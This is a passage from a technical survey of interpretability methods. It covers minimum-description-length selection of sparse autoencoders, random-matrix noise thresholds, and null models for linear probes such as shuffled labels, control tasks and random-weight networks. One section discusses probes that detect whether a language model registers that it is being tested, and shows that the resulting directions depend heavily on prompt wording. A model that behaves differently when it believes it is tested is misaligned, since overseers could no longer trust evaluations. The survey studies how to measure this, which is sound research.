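Researchers can apply the same idea to an SAE by treating the activations, instead of labels, as the message to send. This is useful because explained variance and L0 are not enough to choose a dictionary. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011) points out that sparse models are nested, meaning that a larger one can do everything a smaller one can. As with larger probes, adding latents or allowing more of them to be active never worsens the best achievable fit. Even with L0 fixed, a wider dictionary can still lower the error. At the extreme, a dictionary that only lists the data, with one latent for every activation, reconstructs everything perfectly with an L0 of 1.

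### The code and its settings

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations, which they call the MDL-SAE (for minimal description length). The sender transmits the latent values $z$ for each token and, once, the decoder:

$$\text{DL}=|z|_{\text{bits}}+|\text{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}$$

A complete code would also send the remaining error. They cap it instead, and look for the smallest DL among SAEs whose loss stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With enough tokens the decoder's share becomes negligible, so they drop it. If $D$ is the number of latents and $B$ the number of bits per value, the cost per token is at most about

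$$L_0\,(B+\log_2D)$$

because each active latent needs an index and a value. Their selection procedure has five steps:

1. Choose $\varepsilon$, either as a reconstruction error or as the rise in the language model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latent values more and more coarsely until the loss no longer meets it.
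4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded values, including the zeros, and add these up.
5. Keep the SAE with the smallest total.

The data determine the precision, but the researcher has to choose the tolerance, and that choice may affect which SAE scores best. In the online discussion of *Interpretability as Compression*, a reader asked whether one SAE might be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one. One of the authors expected this to happen with a fixed precision, but they had not tested it rigorously.

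### Counting the bits

Take a dictionary of 16,384 latents with exactly 32 active on each token. An index takes 14 bits, so 32 indices take 448. But the order of the indices carries no information, and a code for the unordered set needs only

$$\log_2\binom{16{,}384}{32}\approx330\text{ bits}$$

At 7 bits each, the values add 224 bits, for a total of 554. The table compares this dictionary with two that are eight times wider and sparser, assuming all three have the same reconstruction error.

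| Latents | Active | Bits to name the active set | Total with 7-bit values | Total with 16-bit values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 32 | 330 | 554 | 842 |
| 131,072 | 24 | 329 | 497 | 713 |
| 131,072 | 28 | 378 | 574 | 826 |

Both wide dictionaries beat the narrow one on L0. With 7-bit values, only the wide dictionary with 24 active latents has a shorter description length than the narrow one, and the break-even point is between 26 and 27 active latents. With 16-bit values, the wide dictionary with 28 active latents also beats the narrow one, so rounding too finely favours sparse dictionaries.

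The assumption of equal error matters a great deal. If the error is Gaussian and spread evenly over 768 dimensions, a rise in explained variance from 90% to 91% shortens the description of the error by $\tfrac{768}{2}\log_2\tfrac{10}{9}\approx58$ bits, as much as the difference between the first two rows.

Leaving the decoder out of the description length is safer. The wide decoder has 88 million more weights than the narrow one, or about 705 million more bits at 8 bits per weight. The wide dictionary saves 57 bits per token, which offsets those extra bits after about 12 million tokens. With only a million tokens, the narrow dictionary would give the shorter total description by about 650 million bits. Counting a fixed number of bits per weight also overstates the description length of a singular model, for which the learning coefficient would be the better measure.

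### GPT-2 and handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula with a public SAE for GPT-2, an early language model. The SAE has about 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average. At 7 bits per value, encoding a token's activation with it takes 1,405 bits, while sending the 768 coordinates directly takes 5,376. For the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, they give 13,993 bits. However, they got this figure by multiplying the index length by 7, and their formula adds 7 instead, which gives 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest code of the three, but by a much smaller margin.

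The comparison with raw coordinates is also less favourable than it looks, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance. Rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits are needed to encode data with a given error, provides a fairer baseline. Gaussian noise with equal variance in all 768 dimensions can be coded with an error of 7% in $\tfrac{768}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.07}\approx1{,}473$ bits, and any other distribution with the same total variance needs no more than that. The SAE's 1,405 bits are only about 5% below this bound, which holds even for data with no structure. Ignoring the order of the indices would lower the SAE's total to about 1,100 bits.

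For their experiment, they trained SAEs of many widths directly on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. All the SAEs had a mean squared error of about 0.0150, and they found that 5 bits per value were enough. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, while very wide and sparse SAEs learned nearly whole digits from the dataset. An intermediate dictionary gave the shortest code, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. The paper plots the dictionary sizes without listing them.

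Strokes are a sensible way to decompose digits, but the only evidence that they are the correct decomposition is that they look right. The experiment did not use activations from a trained network, and the selection procedure was not repeated on a language model.

### Earlier description-length methods

*Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) had already used code length to choose both the number of active directions and the size of the dictionary. Ramírez and Sapiro developed the approach to remove noise from images, where a standard method required users to tune six settings by hand. Their code length covers the error, the coefficients and the dictionary, so users don't have to set an error tolerance. Earlier work had applied description length to fixed dictionaries such as wavelets, usually assuming that values were rounded so finely that precision added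 only a constant to the code length. Ramírez and Sapiro found that the best precision is often too coarse for that assumption to hold.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) applied a similar idea to neural networks, suggesting that features might be defined as the simplest factorisation of the activations. The experimenters projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, learned dictionaries of different sizes and added up the information in the codes and the dictionary. The best trade-off between error and information came when the dictionary had the true number of features. They wrote that a similar "bounce" in real data would be significant evidence for real features, but asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard their MNIST minimum as such a bounce, but the true number of features in MNIST is unknown, so the minimum can't be checked against it.

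### When one feature splits into several

Wider dictionaries often replace one broad latent with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. Some splits add a useful distinction, but others only lower L0.

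Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a simple case with two yes-or-no properties, A and B. One dictionary has a latent for each property. Another has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The two dictionaries give identical reconstructions, but L0 is always lower with three latents because tokens with both properties need one active latent instead of two.

Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. The two-latent code uses 0.938 bits per token, twice the entropy of a 10% event. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens and the three-latent code uses 0.954 bits, so the split lengthens the description. If they occur together on 5% of tokens, the three-latent code uses 0.859 bits, so the split shortens it. The two codes are equally long when the correlation between A and B is about 0.16.

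This preference comes from a restriction on the code. Without it, both dictionaries would need the same number of bits, because they describe the same four cases. Ayonrinde and colleagues require "independent additivity", meaning that one can understand each latent separately and add up the explanations. They therefore code each latent separately too, which takes extra bits when the latents depend on each other.

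Choosing the dictionary with the shortest description can remove a broad feature. Suppose 10% of tokens refer to animals and 2% to birds. Separate latents for "animal" and "bird" take 0.610 bits, while "bird" and "other animal" take 0.544, so a standard SAE's code is shorter without a general animal latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code that sends the bird latent only when the animal latent is active. This takes 0.541 bits and keeps the general feature, but it requires a different SAE design and is less than 1% shorter than the code for "bird" and "other animal".

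Splitting can also result from the shape of a feature. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that splitting is unavoidable when a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents allowed to fire together and the error has to be low. For example, suppose a feature's values lie on a circle. If only one latent may fire at a time and the squared error may not exceed 1%, the SAE needs 32 latents to cover the circle, and each would look like a separate feature. If two may fire together, four latents are enough.

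### The Marchenko–Pastur edge

Random matrix theory offers a different way to separate structure from noise, by counting the principal components whose variance is too large for noise. *Number of relevant directions in Principal Component Analysis and Wishart random matrices* (2011) describes pure Gaussian noise as the natural null model for this count. If all $d$ coordinates of $n$ activations are independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and both numbers are large, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the variances of the components between

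$$\sigma^2\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

For 1,500 activations with 768 coordinates, the upper edge is $2.94\,\sigma^2$, so a component with nearly three times the average variance may be noise. The test also misses weak structure, because a real direction stands out only if its true variance exceeds $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{d/n})$, which is $1.72\,\sigma^2$ here.

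In *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, Ettori (2026) compressed BERT by keeping only the directions above the edge and retraining the network after each cut. The model shrank by 80.9% and its average accuracy rose by 1.8%. Retraining could have compensated for lost information, so this does not show that the discarded directions were noise. The noise level was also adjustable. Ettori started it at a chosen quantile of the observed variances, and quantiles well above the median removed too much and hurt accuracy.

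Activations violate the law's assumptions in several ways, starting with unequal variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components account for 50–90% of the variance in some layers of some language models. If one component accounts for 90%, the average variance of the others is a tenth of the overall average, so the edge moves by a factor of ten depending on whether $\sigma^2$ includes that component.

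Heavy-tailed activations can also create an outlying component from a single token. The same study found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. One such value among 1,500 activations adds about 43,000 to the variance of its coordinate.

Dependence between tokens also moves the edge. With 100,000 independent activations, the edge would be $1.18\,\sigma^2$. If the 100,000 activations instead came from 500 reviews and, in the extreme case, every token in a review had the same noise vector, there would be only 500 independent observations and the edge would rise to $5.01\,\sigma^2$. Repeated words have a similar effect. In the theoretical model of *How Does Attention Help?* (2026), the noise follows the Marchenko–Pastur law only in the limit of an infinite vocabulary.

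Even with a correct noise model, the edge could not validate an SAE, because it can give at most 768 directions in a 768-dimensional space, while a dictionary may have 16,384. It also identifies only a subspace, not the individual directions within it.

### Short codes with misleading latents

*Interpretability as Compression* led to bolder claims in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which says that description length prevents undesirable splitting, gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's width, and ensures a unique explanation. The uniqueness claim seems too strong, since in the earlier example a dictionary of 131,072 latents with 27 active would need 555 bits, only one more than the narrow dictionary. The paper does not settle how to ensure that the chosen features affect the network's behaviour.

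Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, challenge the link between short codes and clean features. They measure code length by L0 and ask how much worse an SAE must do if each latent may represent only one concept. If concepts often occur together, the best SAE combines them. For example, two concepts that always appear together, on 20% of tokens, take 1.44 bits with separate latents but 0.72 with a combined one. The proofs that quantify this penalty assume perpendicular concepts that are either on or off, which they describe as a simplification. They also tested common measures of interpretability on SAEs for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models, and none clearly behaved as a measure of mixing should.

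Activations can be compressed into very short codes without using features. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) trained a compressor for the activations of GPT-2 Small. At one layer, it needed only 150 bits per token to preserve the model's accuracy in predicting text, compared with 12,288 bits uncompressed. Its error measure differs from an SAE's, so the code lengths are not directly comparable, but they show that code length depends heavily on whether people must be able to understand each latent separately. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) accepts that the complexity of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and knowledge.

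A short code is also weak evidence about any single latent. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 adds about 0.00025 bits per token, including the bits for its value. A thousand such latents, all meaningless, would add only 0.25 bits per token to a total of 554. Dead latents add nothing if the code length excludes the decoder. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are real either, since an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still recover few of the true features.

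A short code also doesn't show that training produced the structure. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a dictionary with one latent per token can encode any input embedding in 15.6 bits and reconstruct it perfectly. This works equally well if the embeddings are random. Activations in the deeper layers of an untrained network also reflect regularities in the text, which can shorten an SAE's code. The code therefore supports the second claim, that the structure goes beyond the input, only if it is shorter than the code for an untrained copy of the network at the same relative error.

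## Shuffled labels, control tasks and untrained networks as comparisons for probes

A probe's accuracy or code length means little until we know how the same method scores when there is no structure to find. Researchers measure this by repeating the whole analysis on a null model and comparing the results. A null model is a version of the labels, inputs or network that lacks the structure being tested for. A probe can outperform one null model but not another, because each removes something different.

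| Null model | What it preserves | What a better real score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations and label frequencies | Activations and labels are related |
| One random label per word (control task) | Activations and a fixed link from words to labels | The probe is better at the real task than at memorising words |
| Surface features of the text | Text and real labels | Activations predict more than those features do |
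| Network with all weights random | Text, real labels and architecture | Training made the label easier to read |
| Random layers on top of trained embeddings | The above, plus the trained embeddings | Trained layers make the label easier to read than random ones do |

### The Monte Carlo p-value

If a null model involves randomness, a researcher can generate many versions of it and turn the comparison into a test. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the real score and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ the scores of $B$ independent null models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the standard formula:

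$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If the real data were another draw from the null model, the real score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores. With $B=100$, its probability of being in the top five would be 5/101, or just under 5%. The 1 in the p-value's numerator counts the real score itself. Without it, a real score above all the null scores would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

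The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100. The error guarantee holds for any $B$, so 20 draws are enough for a single test at the 5% level. Running several tests takes more draws if a Bonferroni correction is used, because it divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For one test on each of BERT's 13 layers, including the embeddings, the cut-off is $0.05/13$, or about 0.0038, which takes at least 259 draws to reach.

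Because of this floor, a score that narrowly beats every null model gets the same p-value as one that beats them all by a wide margin. Researchers therefore often also report an effect size $Z$, which is the real score minus the average null score, divided by the standard deviation of the null scores.

### Shuffled labels

In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, refits the probe and repeats this many times. Shuffling removes any relationship between activations and labels but leaves both sets of values unchanged. The test detects scores that come from overfitting. For instance, the training accuracy of the earlier 769-parameter probe would get a p-value close to 1.

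The shuffle has to preserve the dependence between examples. In the earlier dataset of 100,000 tokens from 500 film reviews, every token has its review's label, and the design effect for a noise feature is 20.9. Shuffling the labels token by token gives null correlations with a standard deviation of 0.0032, but the noise feature's correlation with the real labels varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.0145. The noise feature therefore passes at the 5% level about 67% of the time. Shuffling labels among whole reviews, so that all 200 tokens of a review still share one label, lowers that rate to 5%.

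A low p-value supports the first of the five claims that "real" can imply, that the association holds beyond the sample. It doesn't show where the association comes from, because shuffling the labels breaks every link to them at once, including links through the wording or length of the text.

### Repeating the choice of layer inside the null

Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. If 13 layers were independent and none had any signal, there would be a 49% chance that at least one would pass a significance test at the 5% level.

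In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to detect wrong medical answers in four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their data were 500 exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, which a language model had rewritten in four styles. They trained the probes on textbook-style versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 by chance. In the textbook style, the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.775 on average.

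As a check, they shuffled the training labels, and AUROC fell to 0.488. But 0.488 is an average over all layers, whereas 0.775 comes from the best layer, which they chose using the test questions. In the paper's appendix, the best layer with shuffled labels averaged 0.539 in the textbook style and reached 0.622 in one of the 16 combinations of model and style.

These null scores vary by chance. With 100 correct and 100 wrong test answers, sampling alone gives a single layer's AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.04. A probe fitted to shuffled training labels may also happen to point partly along a direction that separates the real test labels. Choosing the layer with the highest AUROC favors layers whose scores were raised by chance in either way.

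The medical probes clearly beat the correct comparison as well, so the paper's conclusion stands. A weaker probe with an AUROC of 0.60 would be a different matter. It would look convincing next to 0.488 but not next to 0.622. The remedy is to repeat the search for every shuffle:

$$T_b=\max_{\ell}T_{b,\ell}$$

where $T_{b,\ell}$ is the score at layer $\ell$ after shuffle $b$. The researcher then compares the best real score with these best null scores. If the original analysis also searched over penalties or token positions, each shuffle has to include that search too. Another solution is to choose the layer on separate validation data.

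Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, comes close to this standard. He gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests that conflicted mildly with values developers commonly train into models, and it answered 42 with a clarifying question. He then trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict which requests would get one. With 8,192 coordinates and only 100 labels, overfitting was a serious risk, so he chose the penalty by cross-validation nested inside the cross-validation that measured accuracy. He reran this whole procedure for 200 shuffles of the labels at each layer.

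The best layer had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.866. From layer 16 onward, every probe beat all 200 of its shuffles, giving a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. Each layer was compared only with its own shuffles, so the test did not account for picking the best layer. Correcting for the 20 layers tested would require a p-value of 0.0025, which is lower than 200 shuffles can give. Chance is still a poor explanation, since 16 layers in a row beat every shuffle, but 0.866 is probably a slightly optimistic estimate of accuracy on new prompts.

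### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling labels token by token cannot measure how well a probe memorises words. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a probe can do well by recognising each word and recalling its usual tag, but shuffling gives each occurrence of a word a random tag, so the word no longer has a usual one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the control task that Voita and Titov later used, which gives each distinct word a fixed random tag. They draw these tags from the 45 real ones, with about the same frequencies, and a probe can predict them only by memorising words. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test tokens whose words also occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

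Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for several probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo:

| Part-of-speech probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
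| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The hidden layers improved accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising. In a second task, probes predicted which word each word depends on grammatically. The control task for this assigned each distinct word one of three fixed rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative.

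Common ways of restricting a probe did not always improve its selectivity. Dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training, lowered the selectivity of both multilayer part-of-speech probes, and early stopping did not reliably raise it. Small hidden layers and strong weight penalties improved selectivity, but only at certain settings. Training on fewer sentences made the part-of-speech probes more selective, but it made the dependency probes much less accurate.

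Low selectivity shows that a probe could have relied on memorised words, but it doesn't show that the probe did so. Looking up each word's usual tag is only about 86% accurate in English, according to the earlier work on Pareto probing. So a probe with 97.3% accuracy is probably using more than word identity, even if its selectivity is only 4.5.

Selectivity is harder to interpret when comparing layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer than on the first (96.6% versus 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 versus 26.0). The gain came from the random tags, on which its accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's lead in accuracy may come from easier access to word identity. However, Voita and Titov's codes for the real tags were shorter at the first layer, so the two criteria rank the layers differently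 on how well they represent parts of speech.

### The 2022 objection to control tasks

Control tasks are meant to measure what the probe can learn by itself. If they did, accuracy on random tags would be the same whichever network supplied the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used a linear probe, a multilayer probe and a prompting method, which trains input vectors that get GPT-2 itself to output the tag.

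| Method | Trained GPT-2, real / random tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real / random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% / 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% / 35.8% | 3.1 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% / 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% / 45.7% | 2.2 |
| Prompting | 94.3% / 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% / 7.7% | 5.5 |

Accuracy on random tags fell sharply for all three methods when the weights were random, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. The two null models also lead to different conclusions about which method is best. Prompting looks like the worst method on the trained network because it has the lowest selectivity. But it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%) on the random network, so there it looks like the method that learns least by itself.

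Accuracy on a control task measures how easily a given probe can identify words from given activations and attach arbitrary labels to them. Selectivity is therefore useful for choosing between probes on the same activations, but unreliable for ranking layers or networks, because a layer can have higher selectivity just because words are harder to identify from its activations.

### Baselines that use only the text

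A control task measures whether a probe could use a shortcut. To measure how well a particular shortcut predicts the real labels, researchers train a text-only baseline, which is a classifier that uses simple features of the text, such as its length or the words it contains. They evaluate it on the same test examples as the probe.

Mishra and colleagues found such a shortcut in their medical data. The language model that rewrote the answers tended to make correct ones longer, and a classifier using only word count had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77. The probes scored between 0.61 and 0.81 across models and styles, so length could explain much of their success. The researchers then trained and tested probes on the original exam answers, where word count scored only 0.52. These probes averaged 0.653, compared with 0.775 on the rewritten answers. Length therefore doesn't explain the whole signal,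 but the drop suggests that length or other traces of the rewriting may explain some of it.

A smaller language model can also serve as a baseline. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, which had produced none of the responses he was predicting. This probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, because ambiguous prompts are more likely to receive a clarifying question and even a small model represents ambiguity. The probe on the larger model scored 0.866, and its lead of about 14 points is better evidence about that model's own state than the full score. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that part of this lead may come from the larger model representing the same prompts in more detail.

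### Networks with random weights

Researchers can use an untrained copy of the network as a baseline without having to identify the right text features. The copy's activations still depend on the words in the text, as in the 300-sentence BERT demonstration. The appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments that compare a trained network with 100 randomised ones.

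In the sentiment experiment, the researchers used 1,000 sentences from IMDb reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence and measured a linear probe's accuracy by tenfold cross-validation. Probes on every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing. Their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the 100 re-initialised copies at any layer, although the effect size rose in the later layers.

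The part-of-speech experiment used individual tokens from 500 sentences. The trained network again did much better than the simple baseline of guessing the most common tag. Only the middle layers passed the comparison with the re-initialised networks, and the effect sizes were much smaller.

The researchers then tested whether Pythia-160M represents geography. They averaged its activations over the tokens of each place name and trained ridge regressions to predict latitude and longitude. The null networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings but had random weights in all the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates ($R^2 \approx 0.45$). Passing them through random layers reduced $R^2$ to about 0.38 at the last layer. Probes on the trained network's late layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than probes on the random ones. With 100 random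 networks, the p-value could not fall below 0.0099, so the effect size is more informative.

A probe can fail this kind of test even when the information is present. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and between 78% and 82% accurate on the random ones. The p-value will be high, even though the probe predicts the label with about 80% accuracy in both cases. The failed test means only that the experiment found no evidence that training made the label easier to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about part-of-speech information, much of which a linear probe can read from the token embeddings and can still read after they pass through random layers.

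The test can also miss a real improvement. In the sentiment experiment, each fold had only 900 training sentences for activations with 768 coordinates, so the fits were probably noisy. The upward trend in the later layers is worth retesting with more sentences.

The comparison also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Re-initialising all of them tests the effect of training as a whole. The Pythia experiment tests only the layers above the embeddings, so it doesn't count the geography that the embeddings learned in training. Trained layers can also beat random ones without improving on the embeddings. A last layer with an $R^2$ of 0.42 would beat the random layers' 0.38, but the coordinates would be harder to read from it than from the embeddings.

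*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a null model. Rotations cannot test a linear probe with a ridge penalty, because the probe's weights can rotate with the activations and leave every prediction unchanged. Every null score would equal the real score, giving a p-value of 1. Rotations are useful for testing claims about single neurons, where the choice of axes matters.

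Beating an untrained network is limited evidence for a particular concept, because training can change activations in ways that make any label easier to read. Li and colleagues found that training GPT-2 raised their multilayer probe's accuracy by 46 points on real tags and by 24 points on meaningless random tags. For their linear probe, the gains were 51 and 13 points. The evidence is stronger if the gain is much larger than on a control task.

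### Perfect accuracy from the format of a task

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, give an extreme example of a confound that a permutation test cannot detect. They trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). The confound was that each kind of reasoning came from a different dataset of 250 questions, as is common. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate in cross-validation, higher than with any of 5,000 shuffles of the labels.

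Each label corresponded to one dataset, so a probe for which dataset a question came from was also 100% accurate. The abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four, and the datasets also differed in vocabulary and subject. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the kind of reasoning and the format. If the probe scores higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, at least one of these links exists, but the comparison doesn't show which.

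Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression to remove the effects of dataset, number of options and response length from the activations. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation. The result cannot support that conclusion, because the dataset and the label coincide, so removing the effect of the dataset also removes any linear trace of the kind of reasoning. They acknowledge that the procedure may remove real signal. The experiment does show that perfect accuracy in this design is no evidence that the model represents kinds of reasoning, which is a problem for the fourth claim, that the feature matches its name.

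A matched design removes the link between label and format before training. Sahoo and colleagues recommend using questions with the same layout, vocabulary and number of options for every kind of reasoning, or comparing subtypes within one dataset. Mishra and colleagues closely matched the answers in one of their test sets, which had 84 medical questions from an online forum. Each wrong answer was a small edit of the correct one, such as a different drug or an added "not", and the two differed in length by at most two words. Word count had an AUROC of 0.51 on these pairs. Probes trained on the exam questions scored 0.695 and 0.680 on the two larger models, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the two smaller ones.

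Matching controls only the differences a researcher has thought of. Testing on wordings or datasets the probe never saw in training can reveal others. When Mishra and colleagues tested their textbook-trained probes on held-out questions in the other three styles, AUROC fell by 0.095 on average. It fell by 0.12 on one new set of exam questions and by 0.21 on a second, where it averaged only 0.561. They rewrote 100 questions from the second set in the format of the training questions, leaving the answers unchanged, and AUROC was still 0.559, so the format was not the main cause of the drop. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how that exam's wrong answers were written.

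If a probe succeeds on new data, that is good evidence that it didn't rely on a shortcut that exists only in the training set. Failure is more ambiguous, because the probe may have learned a shortcut or the network may represent the same concept differently in different kinds of text.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

The prompt around a task can determine a probe's result even when the task text stays the same. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a language model registers that it is being tested. The usual method subtracts the average activation on prompts that resemble ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test, treats the difference as a direction, and measures how well that direction separates new examples. The method does not specify how to word the announcement.

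Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. The tasks inside the framings were identical. In four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, he correlated the resulting score with the logarithm of model size. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. With one test framing held fixed, changing the ordinary-use framing moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends with model size, and both of their correlations fall within Noël's range.

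Four models are very few for a correlation, but random error in the test examples does not explain the spread. The slopes were similar when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the examples, and both signs also appeared in two other model families. The directions also varied with the pair of framings. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, which is still far more similar than unrelated directions would be in such a large space. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings, so some shared component may exist, but no single prompt isolates it.

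A permutation test with one prompt misses this problem because the real and shuffled analyses use the same prompt. The separation may be highly significant for that prompt but disappear or reverse with another. The score is the largest value of $|\text{AUROC}-0.5|$ over all layers, which is above zero even for a meaningless direction, so the null scores must be computed with the same absolute value and maximum. The test examples are also easy to separate by form, since one class is synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other is real user requests. Noël found that directions with no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

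He proposes a crossed design, which pairs every test framing with every ordinary framing, and reporting all the scores. A researcher can also check a particular direction by building it from some of the framings and measuring how well it separates the activations that the other framings produce. The two sets of framings should also use different tasks, so that the direction cannot benefit from familiar content.

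Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, shows why more test examples are no substitute for more prompts. Leaving out some smaller terms, the reliability of a comparison between models is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{prompt}}/n_p+\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{item}}/n_i}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of prompts and $n_i$ the number of samples of test examples. The term $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance due to real differences between models. The two interaction terms measure how much the ranking of the models changes with the prompt or with the examples. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly repeatable ranking.

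In the Qwen2.5 data, the interaction with the prompt was 13.4 times as large as the interaction with the examples. Reliability with one prompt and one sample of examples was 0.018. Using unlimited examples would raise it only to 0.021, while using unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. These estimates come from four models and one researcher's choice of framings, so the exact values may not hold for other probes.

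## Random baselines and known answers for sparse autoencoders

An SAE is trained without labels, so there are none to shuffle and most of the null models for probes do not apply. Researchers have instead randomised the network under study, or parts of the SAE, and checked whether the usual scores fall. They have also trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features are known, and compared SAEs with ordinary probes on practical tasks.

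### How a language model scores a latent

Automated interpretability scoring, or autointerp, measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used this version:

1. Collect up to 15 text sequences on which the latent is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common, for example "math expressions".
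3. Build a test set of 50 sequences that activate the latent and 50 random ones that do not.
4. Give a second copy of the language model only the description and ask it which sequences activate the latent.
5. Report the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 0.5.

Other versions require finer predictions. In fuzzing, the scorer sees text with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the latent. In simulation, which takes more compute, the scorer predicts the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

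A description that is too broad can still score well on a balanced test set. Suppose a latent fires on one sequence in 1,000, always about Paris, and the description is "French cities", which fits one sequence in 100. On a test set of 50 activating and 50 random sequences, the scorer gets all the activating ones right. On average, fewer than one of the random ones mentions a French city, so accuracy is about 99.5%. In ordinary text, however, only a tenth of the sequences that fit the description would activate the latent. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature matches its name.

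### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs from trained and random networks, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
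| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, redrawn with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, except that the input and output embeddings stay as trained |
| Control | The input vectors, redrawn every time a token occurs, while the weights stay as trained |

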